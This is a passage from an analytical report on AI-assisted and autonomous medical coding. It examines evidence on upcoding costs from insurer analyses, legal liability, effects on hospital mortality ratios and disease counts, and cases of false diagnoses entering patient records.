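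Some experimental evidence on time pressure comes from pathology. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making Under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, asked 28 experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in images, with AI advice. The advice improved their results overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. Time pressure did not make this more frequent but made the effect more severe. Coders under pressure might behave differently, since they can save time by not opening a document at all.

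### Coding without human review

For certain visits, some American hospitals use what vendors call autonomous coding. *What is autonomous coding, and why is it so important* (Rachetta, 2024) defines this as software producing a final set of codes ready for billing without human interaction. Rachetta, who works in marketing at the coding software company Solventum, also describes an organisation that trained its emergency department coders not to review codes that met certain criteria. The coders still opened each record and clicked "accept", so an auditor reading the system's logs might conclude that a person had approved every code.

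According to Rachetta, the industry expects autonomous coding to be 95% accurate, the same standard it sets for human coders. Rachetta does not say whether this means 95% of codes or 95% of visits. Either would be demanding, since British audits found a median accuracy of about 83%. An administrator can decide which kinds of visit the software codes alone and what share of those visits a person reviews. If that share is small, an error in how the software reads a common phrase could repeat across thousands of claims before a reviewer saw one.

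The published results come mainly from the companies selling the software. Solventum's *Autonomous medical coding real results* covers an unnamed health system that uses the software in emergency departments at 12 sites. In March 2026, 63% of visits there qualified for automation, according to the company. Qualifying visits can still get wrong codes, and no published trial has compared them with a matched group coded by people. The Scandinavian article describes an older system based on text patterns that assigned 160,000 codes over 16 months in 2017 and 2018. It was about 100 times as fast as manual coding, but its F1 was about 61.

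Hospital stays are harder to automate than emergency visits. Solventum's *Inpatient autonomous coding AI* warns against adapting outpatient coding models to inpatient work, which requires an account of the whole stay and often starts before the patient goes home. Jason Burke, a vice president at Solventum, told TechTarget that up to 70% of inpatient coding and 90% of outpatient coding could be automated within two years. The Danish researchers who trained a model on 1.8 million patients put the figure lower, at about half of cases, and still wanted a person to review them.

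## What coding errors do to bills: analyses of insurance claims

An insurance claim lists the codes, DRG and price for a hospital stay, but doesn't include the clinicians' notes. Researchers who analyse millions of claims can measure how much illness hospitals report and what that costs, but they have to infer whether the patients were really that ill. Most of the American dispute over AI coding tools is about that inference.

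### The price of the two errors

Omitting the kidney injury or adding a false sepsis diagnosis would put the invented pneumonia patient's stay in the wrong DRG. *Trend Toward More Expensive Inpatient Hospital Stays in Medicare Emerged Before COVID-19* (2021), a report by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, has fiscal year 2019 payment data for the correct group and the two wrong ones. It lists average payments for the pneumonia groups. For DRG 871, a sepsis group, it lists 581,000 stays and $7.4 billion in payments, or about $12,700 a stay.

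| What the summary does | DRG | Average Medicare payment, 2019 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets both facts right | 194 | $5,691 | None |
| Drops the kidney injury | 195 | $4,175 | $1,516 too little |
| States sepsis as fact | 871 | About $12,700 | About $7,000 too much |

The 2023 averages for the pneumonia groups were close to these, so the smaller gap is probably still about right.

The first error costs the hospital about a quarter of its payment, although it paid for the kidney specialist, the fluids and the daily blood tests. The second error costs Medicare, and therefore taxpayers, money. The patient's own bill would be the same either way, because Medicare charges a fixed deductible for a stay of this length. Under private insurance, employers and members pay for the overpayment through premiums, and a patient who owes a percentage of the bill also pays part of it directly.

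Falsely coding one case of sepsis adds nearly five times as much to a bill as missing one kidney injury removes. The models in the reader studies omitted facts far more often than they invented them, but a tool could still raise or lower the total bill. The effect depends on how often each kind of error changes a code that affects payment, which those studies did not count.

*Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, an article in RACmonitor by the documentation specialist Cheryl Ericson, says that about a quarter of American diagnosis codes count as a complication or comorbidity of either grade. One such code is often enough to raise a stay's severity level. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, hospitals listed an average of 18 secondary diagnoses on stays at the highest severity level in 2019, yet 54% of those stays reached that level because of just one. Medicare paid about $10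 billion more for that 54% than it would have without the one diagnosis, or roughly $5,000 a stay.

### More severe illness on the bills, before language models

Hospitals were reporting increasingly severe illness well before they could buy generative AI. Three studies measured the rise: *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* (Gluckman, Spinelli and colleagues, 2020), the inspector general's report, and *Upcoding Linked To Up To Two-Thirds Of Growth In Highest-Intensity Hospital Discharges* (Crespin, Dworsky and colleagues, 2024).

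| Study | Claims | Stays at the highest severity level | Were patients sicker? | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gluckman and colleagues | National sample, all payers, 2012–16 | Share rose in 15 of the 20 costliest DRG families | Scores for other illnesses rose in only 4 families | At least $1.2 billion extra in 2016 |
| Inspector general | Medicare, 2014–19 | Number rose almost 20% while total stays fell 5% | Average stay at this level fell from 6.9 to 6.4 days | Payments at this level rose by more than $10 billion |
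| Crespin and colleagues | Five states, all payers, 2011–19 | Number rose 41% | Changes in patients, length of stay and hospitals would explain a 13% rise | $14.6 billion extra in 2019 |

Gluckman and colleagues calculated their figure by applying 2016 prices to the 2012 mix of severity levels and comparing the result with what the 2016 mix cost. For pneumonia, the shift in coding was worth $355 a stay. They compared levels only within each DRG family, so their figure leaves out stays that moved from pneumonia to sepsis, the invented patient's costlier error. The likely causes they name are electronic records, financial incentives to improve performance on certain conditions, and hospitals' spending on documentation specialists.

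The inspector general argued that sicker patients would have stayed longer, so the change must have been in billing rather than in the patients. This argument is weaker than it looks because the evidence suggests that coding changed but doesn't show that the new codes were wrong. Stays became shorter at every severity level, and by a larger proportion at the lower ones. Reclassification alone could produce that pattern. If coders move the longest stays in the middle level to the top level, the average falls at both levels even if no patient goes home earlier. HFMA (2021) reported that the American Hospital Association objected at the time that the report ignored increases in the complexity of care. CMS agreed that someone still had to determine how much of the change was upcoding, but it declined to carry out the targeted reviews that the inspector general recommended.

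Crespin and colleagues use "upcoding" more broadly than this report does. They include cases where the higher code accurately reflects how ill the patient was, so their $14.6 billion is an estimate of higher coding intensity, justified or not. They attribute $5.8 billion of this to private insurers, $4.6 billion to Medicare and $1.8 billion to Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes.

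Any study of AI coding therefore has to separate the effect of AI from a trend that had already lasted at least a decade under human coders.

### The Blue Cross Blue Shield analyses

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to estimate the effect of hospitals' AI in dollars. Blue Health Intelligence published it in March 2026. The company is the analytics partner of the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents 31 independent insurers covering more than 100 million Americans. The study analysed hospital claims for privately insured patients from April 2022 to March 2025. It counted an admission as complex if its DRG required a complication or comorbidity, and ranked hospitals by how much their share of complex admissions had grown.

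They then looked at childbirth, particularly acute posthaemorrhagic anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells after heavy bleeding. Its code, D62, counts as a complication. For this part they regrouped the hospitals into those where the share of maternity admissions with the code had grown by at least 30% and those where it had not.

| Measure | Hospitals | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
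| Complex admissions | Fastest-rising tenth | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| Complex admissions | Other 90% | 51.2% | 55.4% |
| Coded anaemia after childbirth | Fast-growing group | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Coded anaemia after childbirth | Others | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Transfusions after childbirth | Fast-growing group | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Transfusions after childbirth | Others | 1.1% | 1.1% |

One Blue Cross insurer also audited maternity records at a hospital system where use of the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the cases met clinical criteria for the anaemia. This is the study's only evidence from patients' records, and it is limited. The insurer chose one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country and used its own obstetrician. Wennberg and colleagues don't report the number of records or the criteria. Some of the cases that failed the audit may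 still have been coded correctly, because a doctor's written diagnosis is enough for the code.

The association published a second analysis in September. Its main result, reported by Reuters in *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026), was that more severe coding cost the member insurers an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this, about 70%. Among patients having major bowel surgery, coded partial blockages of the intestine rose by 55% and coded acidosis, an excess of acid in the body, rose by 33% between early 2023 and late 2025. Coded anaemia also rose in these patients, but transfusions did not.

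*Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a news article, reports that the association noted such diagnoses can rest on a single laboratory value, which makes them easy for software to find. A doctor must still document each diagnosis, but accepting a software suggestion meets that requirement, even if the doctor would not have thought of the diagnosis independently.

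The association argues that the hospitals with the fastest growth in complex coding were using AI, that the extra diagnoses didn't lead to extra treatment, and that the sum it published is the resulting cost.

### Which hospitals used AI

Wennberg and colleagues had no record of which hospitals used which software. They sorted hospitals by coding growth and linked that growth to AI based on its timing, its concentration in a few hospitals and the kind of diagnosis involved. They also list press releases from hospital systems that had bought software to listen to consultations and write the notes, but they don't say whether any of those systems were in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest coding growth.

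The timing only partly fits AI as the explanation. Wennberg and colleagues describe 2022–2023 as a baseline before significant adoption of AI, but the fast-growing tenth of hospitals had already risen from 46.8% to 50.3% by the first quarter of 2023, and to 54.2% by the last quarter, more than half of the total increase. Whatever these hospitals were doing, many had started before the researchers expected AI to matter.

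If the surveys that they cite are roughly right, most hospitals with AI were outside the fast-growing tenth. Nearly a third of American hospitals reported using generative AI in 2024, and 60% of 43 non-profit respondents to another survey were testing or had fully deployed listening software. AI could still have contributed to the rise at the fast-growing hospitals, perhaps because they bought a particular product or set it up differently, but having AI doesn't produce a 13-point rise by itself.

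The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *Study suggests AI is boosting hospital billing*, a web page on the same research, comes closer to the right comparison. The association looked at hospitals that had publicly announced their use of AI, or whose supplier had. At one of them, the measure of complexity rose 6.7% after the announcement, compared with 0.9% at other hospitals in the same state. This result covers only one hospital, and the announcement date may not be the date its coders started using the software. The page then extends the finding to hospitals with no known AI use because their coding followed the same pattern. That reasoning is circular because it infers AI use from rising codes and then attributes the rise to AI.

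Luke Chalker, who oversees data science at the association, was more careful in a CNBC interview. Bot Mutiny quotes him as saying that several factors contribute to coding intensity and that AI tools are "playing a role". DHInsights, a digital health publication, likewise called the March research suggestive but not definitive. A stronger study would need to know when each hospital started using each tool, and to compare its codes before and after that date with those of similar hospitals that had not adopted the tool.

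### Transfusion as a sign of treatment

Wennberg and colleagues chose transfusion partly because claims record it reliably. Claims don't record most of the milder treatments. In HFMA's *Payer study* (2026), Shawn Stack, who directs analysis at the association, points out that doctors manage many cases of anaemia after childbirth with iron, medication or observation. Ericson adds that the first response to heavy bleeding is fluids and drugs that make the womb contract. Transfusion therefore identifies the severe cases, but the coding guidelines also make many milder ones reportable.

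Transfusions also rose by half at the fast-growing hospitals, from 0.8% to 1.2% of maternity admissions, although Wennberg and colleagues describe the rate as relatively flat. These hospitals recorded one transfusion for every five coded cases of anaemia at the start and one for every ten by the end. At the other hospitals, the ratio stayed at about one for every seven.

If the other hospitals' ratio of anaemia codes to transfusions is the standard, a 1.2% transfusion rate would correspond to about 9% of admissions coded for anaemia. The fast-growing hospitals went from 4.0% to 12.3%, so about five points of the rise brought them up to that standard and about three went beyond it. Complex admissions followed a similar pattern. The fastest-rising tenth of hospitals started below the others and finished 4.4 points above them. Earlier undercoding could explain the first part of both increases,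 but it doesn't easily explain why these hospitals overtook the rest, unless the rest were still undercoding.

The extra cases could be diagnoses the patient didn't have, real but trivial conditions, or real conditions that took work to treat. Claims data can't distinguish between these. Ericson concedes that some consulting firms have stretched the diagnosis and that some hospitals may over-report it. Ericson would not ask a doctor about anaemia when the only evidence was a routine daily blood count. Christopher Whaley, an economist and one of Crespin's co-authors, told CNBC that many of the newly captured diagnoses are legitimate but that some raise the payment without affecting the patient's care.

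Disputes over diagnoses that are real but trivial are the hardest to settle by argument, because the code may be correct even though the insurer pays more for the same care. When many mild cases move into a higher-paying group, the average cost of treating that group's patients falls, and the price should fall too. Medicare updates its payment weights every year, so it can recover some of the money, but this also reduces payments to hospitals that did not change their coding. Private insurers have to renegotiate their prices with hospitals instead.

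### How the dollar figures were built

Wennberg and colleagues compared what complex and simple admissions cost in 2024–2025 with what they would have cost if the mix had stayed as it was in 2022–2023. In simplified form:

extra cost = number of admissions × (new complex share − old complex share) × difference in price

If the complex share of an insurer's 100,000 admissions rises from 50% to 54%, and a complex admission costs $4,000 more than a simple one, the extra cost is 100,000 × 0.04 × $4,000, or $16 million. That figure includes every reason for the rise, including sicker patients, better records, false diagnoses, and simple cases that moved out of hospital, and the calculation does not separate out any effect of AI.

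By this method, coding intensity accounts for about a fifth of the 9% rise in inpatient spending per member between 2023 and 2024, or just under two percentage points. This is an estimate of how much the shift in coding added to spending. It measures waste only if none of the extra illness recorded was real, and the cost of AI only if nothing else changed the codes.

The published totals are also easy to confuse.

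| Figure | Date | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $22 million | March 2026 | Anaemia after childbirth only |
| $663 million | March 2026 | Hospital stays |
| $1.67 billion | March 2026 | Outpatient care |
| $942 million | September 2026 | Hospital stays, 2024–2025 against 2023 |
| $653 million | September 2026 | The part of the $942 million due to secondary diagnoses |

The first two rows of the September analysis can't be added to the March figures, because both cover 2024. Wennberg and colleagues describe the $22 million as the extra cost over their whole study period, while the association's web page attributes it to a single year. Their brief covers only hospital stays, so it gives no method for the outpatient figure, the largest of the five.

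The association's September estimate, as quoted by Bot Mutiny, was that the rise in complex conditions "appears to have added" the $942 million, but headlines presented that sum as the cost of AI. Spread over 100 million members and two years, it is less than $5 per person per year, which would be a small part of the increases insurers now expect. Fortune (2026) reports that the consultancy PwC names AI as one of five potential drivers of a rise in health costs of up to 9% in 2027.

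### Sicker patients or better records

Hospitals give two explanations for the rising codes. One is that patients are sicker. The American Hospital Association cites an ageing population, more chronic disease and the move of simpler cases to outpatient clinics, which leaves the harder ones in hospital. It also points to a rise of about 5% in hospitals' case-mix index from 2019 to 2024.

That last figure is poor evidence because the case-mix index, the average DRG weight of a hospital's patients, rises whenever coders report more complications, even if patients are no sicker. The other points are reasonable for hospitals in general, but an ageing population can't explain why coded anaemia tripled among new mothers at some hospitals and barely moved at others. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (Muoio, 2026), Razia Hashmi, the association's vice president of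 clinical affairs, asks why a hospital would diverge from a similar one with similar patients. Hashmi allows that some of the new coding may be correct but thinks technology-assisted upcoding is more likely.

The other explanation is that the tools find illness that hospitals used to leave off their bills. LaPointe (2026) reports in *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* that makers of the software say they are correcting years of under-documentation. Stack makes the same case for hospitals. This explanation also has support from outside the industry, since auditors in England and researchers in Denmark found many conditions missing from the codes. It also fits the fast-growing hospitals' low starting point.

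Vendors advertise that their products raise revenue. Wennberg and colleagues cite one that claims an extra $13,000 a year per clinician and another that promises a fivefold return on the first day. Hospitals could earn that money honestly by coding real conditions. But a tool that looks only for missing codes will raise the bill even if every suggestion is accurate, and it will leave existing unsupported codes in place.

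Nobody publishing figures in this dispute is neutral. The Blue Cross association represents insurers, and the hospital association represents hospitals. Some insurers also have interests on both sides. UnitedHealth, which owns the largest American health insurer, sells hospitals an AI coding product through its Optum business, and more than 100 hospital systems use it, according to *UnitedHealthcare CEO*, an article from Becker's.

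Insurers can also gain from upcoding. In Medicare Advantage, private insurers run Medicare coverage and receive more money for members with more diagnoses. The American Hospital Association points to an official 2025 estimate that upcoding contributed to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans, and to a March 2026 settlement with the Justice Department over one insurer's alleged upcoding. This doesn't show that the Blue Cross analysis is wrong, but because both hospitals and insurers have a financial interest, an independent audit of a random sample of records would carry more weight than another analysis from either side.

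### Insurers' cuts

Insurers have responded without waiting for better evidence, mainly by downcoding, which means paying a claim at a lower level than the hospital billed. Hospitals complain that insurers downcode using automatic rules, without reading the record, and often reverse the decision on appeal. Chalker told CNBC that a qualified clinician reviews every clinical denial at Blue Cross companies, but downcoding may not count as a clinical denial.

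An automatic rule can't distinguish a correct code from a false one. If an insurer's software removed the hypothetical patient's kidney injury code because the injury appeared on the third day and needed only fluids, the hospital would lose about $1,500 it was owed. To recover the money, someone would have to find the specialist's note and write an appeal, and many hospitals might not bother for that amount.

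In January 2026 the Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, brought together leaders from hospitals, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies to discuss AI in billing. Its findings appeared in the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026):

- Hospitals' and doctors' use of AI is raising the severity of what they bill, and so medical spending, even where the codes are accurate.
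- Insurers are responding with across-the-board cuts, whose effect nobody yet knows.
- Those cuts may fall hardest on providers that never bought the tools, which are more often small, rural or independent.
- Changes to payment rules would do more than further technology on either side.

These views come from a workshop whose rules keep speakers anonymous. Insurers there said coding intensity jumped as soon as hospitals started using the tools, but the institute presented no claims data to support this. Axios reported in April that good data for 2025 did not yet exist. The September analysis covers that year, but it comes from insurers and does not show when each hospital adopted AI.

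One of the workshop's proposals would fill that gap by requiring hospitals to disclose when they use AI to produce or support a code, so that regulators and insurers could compare claims with and without it. Participants also generally favoured lowering the prices of services whose coding has risen sharply. That would save money without disputes over individual patients, but it would again penalise hospitals that had not changed their coding, unless the cuts applied only to hospitals that had changed theirs.

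Hospitals have little power to refuse insurers' new payment rules. Ericson explains that an insurer typically gives notice of a policy change, and a hospital that doesn't object in time has accepted it. A hospital that does object may have to leave the insurer's network and lose patients. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports, however, that several insurers paused, delayed or withdrew such policies after doctors and state regulators objected, and that legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI.

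Insurers and hospitals are both buying more software. The insurer Humana expects AI to save it more than $100 million over a few years, and HCA Healthcare, the largest listed American hospital chain, expects all its AI projects to save about $400 million in 2026, according to The Daily Herald's *US insurers and hospitals turn to new AI for age-old battle*. Whaley calls this an "administrative arms race" that has nothing to do with providing care. Even if the two sides' tools cancelled each other out and left every bill unchanged, patients and employers would still pay for both.

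### False claims when software proposed the code

A wrong bill to Medicare can also break the law. Under the False Claims Act, anyone who knowingly submits a false claim for federal money, or causes someone else to submit one, is liable for up to three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth, and the government doesn't have to prove an intent to defraud. An honest mistake is not a violation, but a hospital that discovers an overpayment must return it.

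The Act has no separate rule for codes that software proposed. The hospital is responsible for the claims it submits, and the American Hospital Association accepts that providers have legal, ethical and contractual duties to code appropriately. If a coder accepts a tool's sepsis code for the invented patient after overlooking the note from day two, the hospital has probably made a mistake and owes Medicare about $7,000.

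The errors are harder to call honest if the hospital's own audits had shown that the tool often codes diagnoses that doctors have ruled out, and managers left it running. The same is true if staff were told to accept certain suggestions unread. A software company that knew its product added unsupported codes could be liable for causing false claims. It is still unclear how courts will apply these standards to a code that no person read.

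HFMA describes a study in which Trilliant Health, a company that analyses health care markets, examined office visits at six large health systems that had announced AI note-writing software. Billing had shifted towards more expensive codes. Trilliant argues that fraud is an unlikely explanation, because doctors or software companies would have had to conspire across unrelated organisations. But liability under the Act doesn't require a conspiracy, and several hospitals could each recklessly rely on the same badly configured product. Trilliant also suggests, more persuasively, that doctors may have undercoded for years partly because they feared the Act, and may now feel safer with a detailed record of each visit.

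Most of the Blue Cross claims fall outside this law because the money is private. Those insurers rely on their contracts, state fraud laws and the payment cuts described above. In Medicare, the most likely targets are stays whose price depends on one diagnosis. The inspector general found in 2020 that hospitals had overbilled Medicare by $1 billion through wrong codes for severe malnutrition, a single major complication. An article on JD Supra, which publishes law firms' notes, warns that hospitals with many such stays should expect closer scrutiny.

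Leaving out the code for a kidney injury carries no comparable risk, because a hospital that bills too little has not taken federal money it wasn't owed. Hospitals have a financial reason to look for missing codes and a legal reason to check the codes they add. A tool that suggests only additional diagnoses helps them find missing codes but doesn't help them check the ones they add.

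## What coding errors do to patient care: quality measures, records and research

A wrong code affects care mainly through people who use coded data in bulk, such as regulators comparing hospitals, clinics sending out invitations, researchers counting cases and engineers training software. Few doctors read the codes on a claim, but the next doctor may read a false sentence in a discharge summary and act on it, which can harm the patient.

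### Expected deaths

Regulators and managers often compare hospitals by a mortality ratio:

ratio = 100 × actual deaths / expected deaths

A statistical model uses facts such as age, main diagnosis, emergency admission and coded secondary diagnoses to estimate each patient's risk of dying. The expected number of deaths is the sum of those risks, so a ratio above 100 means more patients died than the model predicted.

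In an invented example, a hospital admits 1,000 people with pneumonia and 90 of them die. The model gives a 15% risk of death to patients who have a code for another serious illness and 5% to everyone else, and 400 of the patients really have such an illness.

| Patients with a code for another serious illness | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (correct) | 90 | 90 | 100 |
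| 200 (half missed) | 70 | 90 | 129 |
| 600 (200 of them false) | 110 | 90 | 82 |

The care is the same in every row, but the hospital might face an investigation it doesn't deserve if half the illnesses are missing, or avoid one it needs if 200 false ones are added. Statisticians regularly re-estimate the risks in such models from the coded data of many hospitals, so if every hospital began coding more illness at once, the ratios would eventually settle back. In the meantime, a hospital that bought a coding tool before its neighbours would look better than them.

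Something like the case in the second row happened in England. Mohammed and Stevens (2013), in *A Simple Insightful Approach to Investigating a Hospital Standardised Mortality Ratio*, examined 74,860 admissions to the two hospitals of the Shropshire and Telford trust. At one of them, the Princess Royal, the ratio rose from 105 to 130 in a year while the number of deaths was fairly stable. Expected deaths must therefore have fallen by about a fifth (105/130 = 0.81). Patients were about as old as before and stayed longer, but coders recorded fewer diagnoses per patient.

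Mohammed and Stevens concluded that fewer recorded diagnoses explained some of the jump, but they couldn't say how much and didn't recode any records. The ratio at the trust's other hospital also rose, from 95 to 110, although its coders were recording more diagnoses. The trust reviewed its own case notes and reported no significant concerns about care, but it had an obvious interest in that finding.

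Over a longer period, fuller coding made English hospitals as a whole look better. In *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?*, Jacques, Fotheringham and colleagues (2013) found that the official mortality ratio fell by 24% while the share of patients with coded additional illnesses rose from 26% to 35%. The ratio still fell by 18% when they left those illnesses out of the model, so coding explains a minority of the improvement. The death rate itself dropped from 4.7 to 4.0 per 100 admissions. CHKS's *HSMRs and their use as a measure of quality report* describes the same mechanism and reports that the number of codes per patient rose by about a third in five years.

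### Improving the ratio through documentation

*Improving the Observed-to-Expected Mortality Ratio* (Overson, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) describes how an American teaching hospital deliberately improved its ratio of observed to expected deaths. The hospital's note templates inserted a diagnosis when the patient's data indicated one, such as "hypokalemia" when potassium was low on admission, though doctors could delete the text. A committee also reviewed the records of patients who had died, looking for illnesses that nobody had written down, and coders queried the doctors about them.

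The hospital's median ratio of actual to expected deaths fell from 1.08 to 0.72. Its expected death rate rose from 2.26% to 2.94%, while the expected rate at about 118 comparable hospitals hardly changed (2.85% to 2.81%). Actual deaths also fell, but Overson and colleagues don't credit the project for that. Based on their medians, the ratio would have fallen only to about 0.94 if the expected rate had stayed at 2.26%.

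The hospital had started well below its peers and finished slightly above them, much like the fast-growing hospitals in the Blue Cross analysis. Earlier underdocumentation probably explains most of the rise. But the committee searched only the records of patients who died. Raising their recorded risk without doing the same for survivors lowers the ratio even if every added diagnosis is true.

The templates also inserted only conditions that were present on admission, so they would have missed the invented pneumonia patient's kidney injury, which began on day three. Leaving out the code for her injury would lower the hospital's expected deaths in a model that counted it, but would also remove a possible complication of care from the hospital's statistics. Managers who cared only about how those statistics looked would want coders to record conditions present on admission more thoroughly than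 those that began in hospital.

### The dispute over palliative care

The code for palliative care, Z51.5, has caused particular trouble in England. Palliative care aims to keep someone with a serious illness comfortable, and is often given at the end of life. Patients with the code are much more likely to die, so a model that includes it predicts more deaths at hospitals that use it often.

England has two main mortality ratios. The official one, the SHMI, grew out of a review for the National Quality Board that also proposed guidance on coding palliative care. It does not adjust for palliative care because trusts vary considerably in how they record it, according to NHS Digital's *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2025). The older ratio, produced by the company Telstra Health UK (formerly Dr Foster), adjusted for palliative care until 2024.

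Telstra Health UK's slides *Palliative Care in the HSMR Discussion* (2022) report that the share of stays coded as palliative ranged from 0.9% to 5.7% across the country. Trusts with their own palliative care team recorded it more readily, so the code partly reflected how a trust organised its staff. The slides compare two trusts with similar numbers of septicaemia patients. The one that recorded palliative care more often had 130 more expected deaths, and patients with the code were four times as likely to die.

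The company tried counting the palliative care code only if it appeared at the start of the stay. A good argument for this is that some patients need palliative care only after their treatment has gone wrong, and allowing for it then would excuse the hospital. In 2021/22 the change would have cut the share of stays counted as palliative from 2.8% to 1.5%, but the gap between the highest and lowest trusts would have stayed at 2.6 percentage points. The company recommended keeping the code in the model, because the model predicted deaths less well without it and trusts that cared for many dying patients would look unfairly bad.

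Two years later, Telstra Health UK (2024) took the opposite view and removed palliative care from its ratio to make comparisons fairer. An academic review it had commissioned supported the change. The company reported that nearly a third of trusts moved to a different performance band for 2022–23. It had also added a frailty score and changed the list of diagnoses and the weights for other illnesses, so it isn't clear how many trusts moved because of palliative care alone.

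### Death rates for a single disease

Coding errors also distort death rates for a single disease by changing which patients get counted. In *Understanding the biases to sepsis surveillance and quality assurance* (Schwarzkopf, Rose and colleagues, 2023), trained doctors reviewed 10,334 records from ten German hospitals. Coders had recorded between 10.7% and 58.5% of the sepsis that the reviewers found, depending on the hospital.

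The researchers then calculated each hospital's risk-adjusted death rate from sepsis, once from the codes and once from the records. The correlation between the two was 0.09, or almost none. With only ten hospitals, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Even so, the differences in coding are wide enough to make a ranking of these hospitals by coded sepsis deaths unreliable.

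It is well established that coding changes quality measures, but there is much less evidence that a misleading measure then leads to worse care. The nearest example is wasted effort. After England changed its sepsis coding guidance in 2017, many hospitals reported higher sepsis mortality, and the hospitals and the national regulator investigated the rise, according to *The impact of changes in coding on mortality reports* (Atkin, Pankhurst and colleagues, 2022). Staff who spend weeks explaining a coding artefact have less time for real problems, but nobody measured the effect on patients.

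### False entries in a patient's own record

Errors in individual records affect patients more directly. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy London man in his twenties who had been to hospital with severe tonsillitis. His general practice used Annie, a tool that suggests codes and summaries for incoming documents. The summary in his record omitted the tonsillitis and instead listed type 2 diabetes, probable heart disease and a number of drugs. It also gave a fictitious address for the hospital, 456 Care Road, Health City.

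He found out because he was invited to diabetic eye screening, and a nurse looked through the record with him the next day. An NHS representative said a member of staff had noticed the errors but got distracted and saved the uncorrected version by mistake. The invitation presumably came from the false diabetes entry, though Nolan doesn't establish whether a code or the text triggered it.

A missing diabetes code is more dangerous than a false one because diabetes can damage the eyes before the patient notices anything. The government guide *Diabetic eye screening* describes a scenario in which a practice used the wrong codes for a person's diabetes, so the monthly data for the screening service left that person out. PHE Screening's *Audits can ensure patients don't slip through diabetic eye screening net* (2016) reports a local audit of people a service had stopped inviting because its records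 said they had never had diabetes or no longer had it. Between 4% and 5% of them did have diabetes. The audit doesn't show whether any of them lost sight as a result.

The largest documented case did not involve AI. Staff at English GP practices were using a messaging system, Accurx, to invite patients for vaccination, and some mistakenly selected the code for a completed vaccination instead of the code for an invitation. Digital Health News' *Thousands of patient records reviewed after GP coding errors* (2025) reports that the errors may have affected 57,000 records in 337 practices. Most concerned the vaccine against respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), which can cause serious lung infections in older people and babies.

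The patients had received their first invitation, but a false vaccination code could stop the reminders. NHS North East London warned in *SNOMED Code in Vaccine Invitations* that some people would remain unprotected, and asked practices to log any harm. The health secretary, Streeting (2025), reported the error to Parliament in July 2025, and Digital Health News quotes him as saying there was "currently no evidence" of harm. This was an early assurance, because practices were still being asked to check their records then.

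These cases show that a wrong code can change the care a person is offered, but not how often a hospital coder's error does so. In England, hospital coders' ICD-10 codes go to a national database, while GP practice staff enter their own codes from the hospital's letter. Staff at British practices generally don't delete a false diagnosis once it is in the record, though they can mark the condition as resolved.

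*Streamlining oversight in Medicare advantage* (2026) ranked private Medicare contracts in the United States by coding intensity, using a 20% sample of 2019 claims. Members of contracts with higher coding intensity less often received the procedures and prescriptions that matched their diagnoses. Some of those diagnoses may have been false or trivial, or the insurers may have provided too little treatment, but it isn't possible to tell which from claims alone.

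### Counting disease

Researchers and health departments use hospital codes because they already exist for millions of stays, but counts based on them can be far off. In the German record review, 1.4% of admissions involved severe sepsis according to the codes, but 3.3% did according to the records. Coders had mostly caught the gravest cases. Of the patients with a code, 41.9% died, compared with 27.8% of the patients who had severe sepsis according to the records. Multiplying these figures gives deaths in about 0.6% of admissions by the codes and 0.9% by the records. A planner who relied on codes would undercount the cases by more than half and the deaths by about a third.

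Researchers can search for combinations of codes instead, but then they pick up patients who never had sepsis.

| How researchers identify severe sepsis | True cases found | Identified cases that were true |
|---|---|---|
| A code for severe sepsis or septic shock | 34.4% | 83.3% |
| Any sepsis code plus a code for organ dysfunction | 40.5% | 74.0% |
| Any infection code plus a code for organ dysfunction | 72.7% | 35.0% |

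Although doctors had ruled out sepsis in the invented patient, she would probably count as a severe sepsis case under the last definition because she has correct codes for pneumonia and acute kidney injury.

Much of the German undercoding of sepsis began with doctors not naming it in the record. Coders then usually didn't code it, and under rules like the American ones they shouldn't have. More accurate coding software would not fix this unless it also prompted someone to ask the doctor.

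A change in coding rules can alter the number of recorded cases as much as errors do. Atkin and colleagues studied 1.08 million English hospital episodes with a sepsis code. The 2017 guidance encouraged coders to record sepsis more readily and to list it ahead of the underlying infection. In a year, episodes with a sepsis code rose from 199,395 to 312,780, and those with sepsis as the main diagnosis rose from 71,400 to 179,760. After a partial reversal of the guidance in 2018, episodes with sepsis as the main diagnosis fell to 135,140.

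Such a change can make treatment look better than it is. Suppose a hospital codes only its 100 most severe sepsis cases, of whom 40 die. It then buys software that finds 100 milder cases, of whom 10 die. The recorded death rate falls from 40% to 25%, even though the software has saved no lives. If the hospital started a sepsis programme in the same month, the programme would seem to have worked.

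In England, the coding changes coincided with new screening for sepsis, and NHS England credited technology with saving hundreds of lives. Atkin and colleagues found a small national fall in sepsis mortality after adjusting for patients' coded illnesses, but they couldn't separate any one hospital's improvement from the change across the country. Hospitals that adopt AI coding at different times could create many such jumps in coded data, and researchers would need the adoption dates to recognise them.

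The payer may also affect how a hospital stay is coded. *Association of Medicare Enrollment With Increased Inpatient Coding Intensity* (2026) found that the same people's stays were coded more intensively when they were on Medicare than before they turned 65, though some patients will also have become sicker with age.

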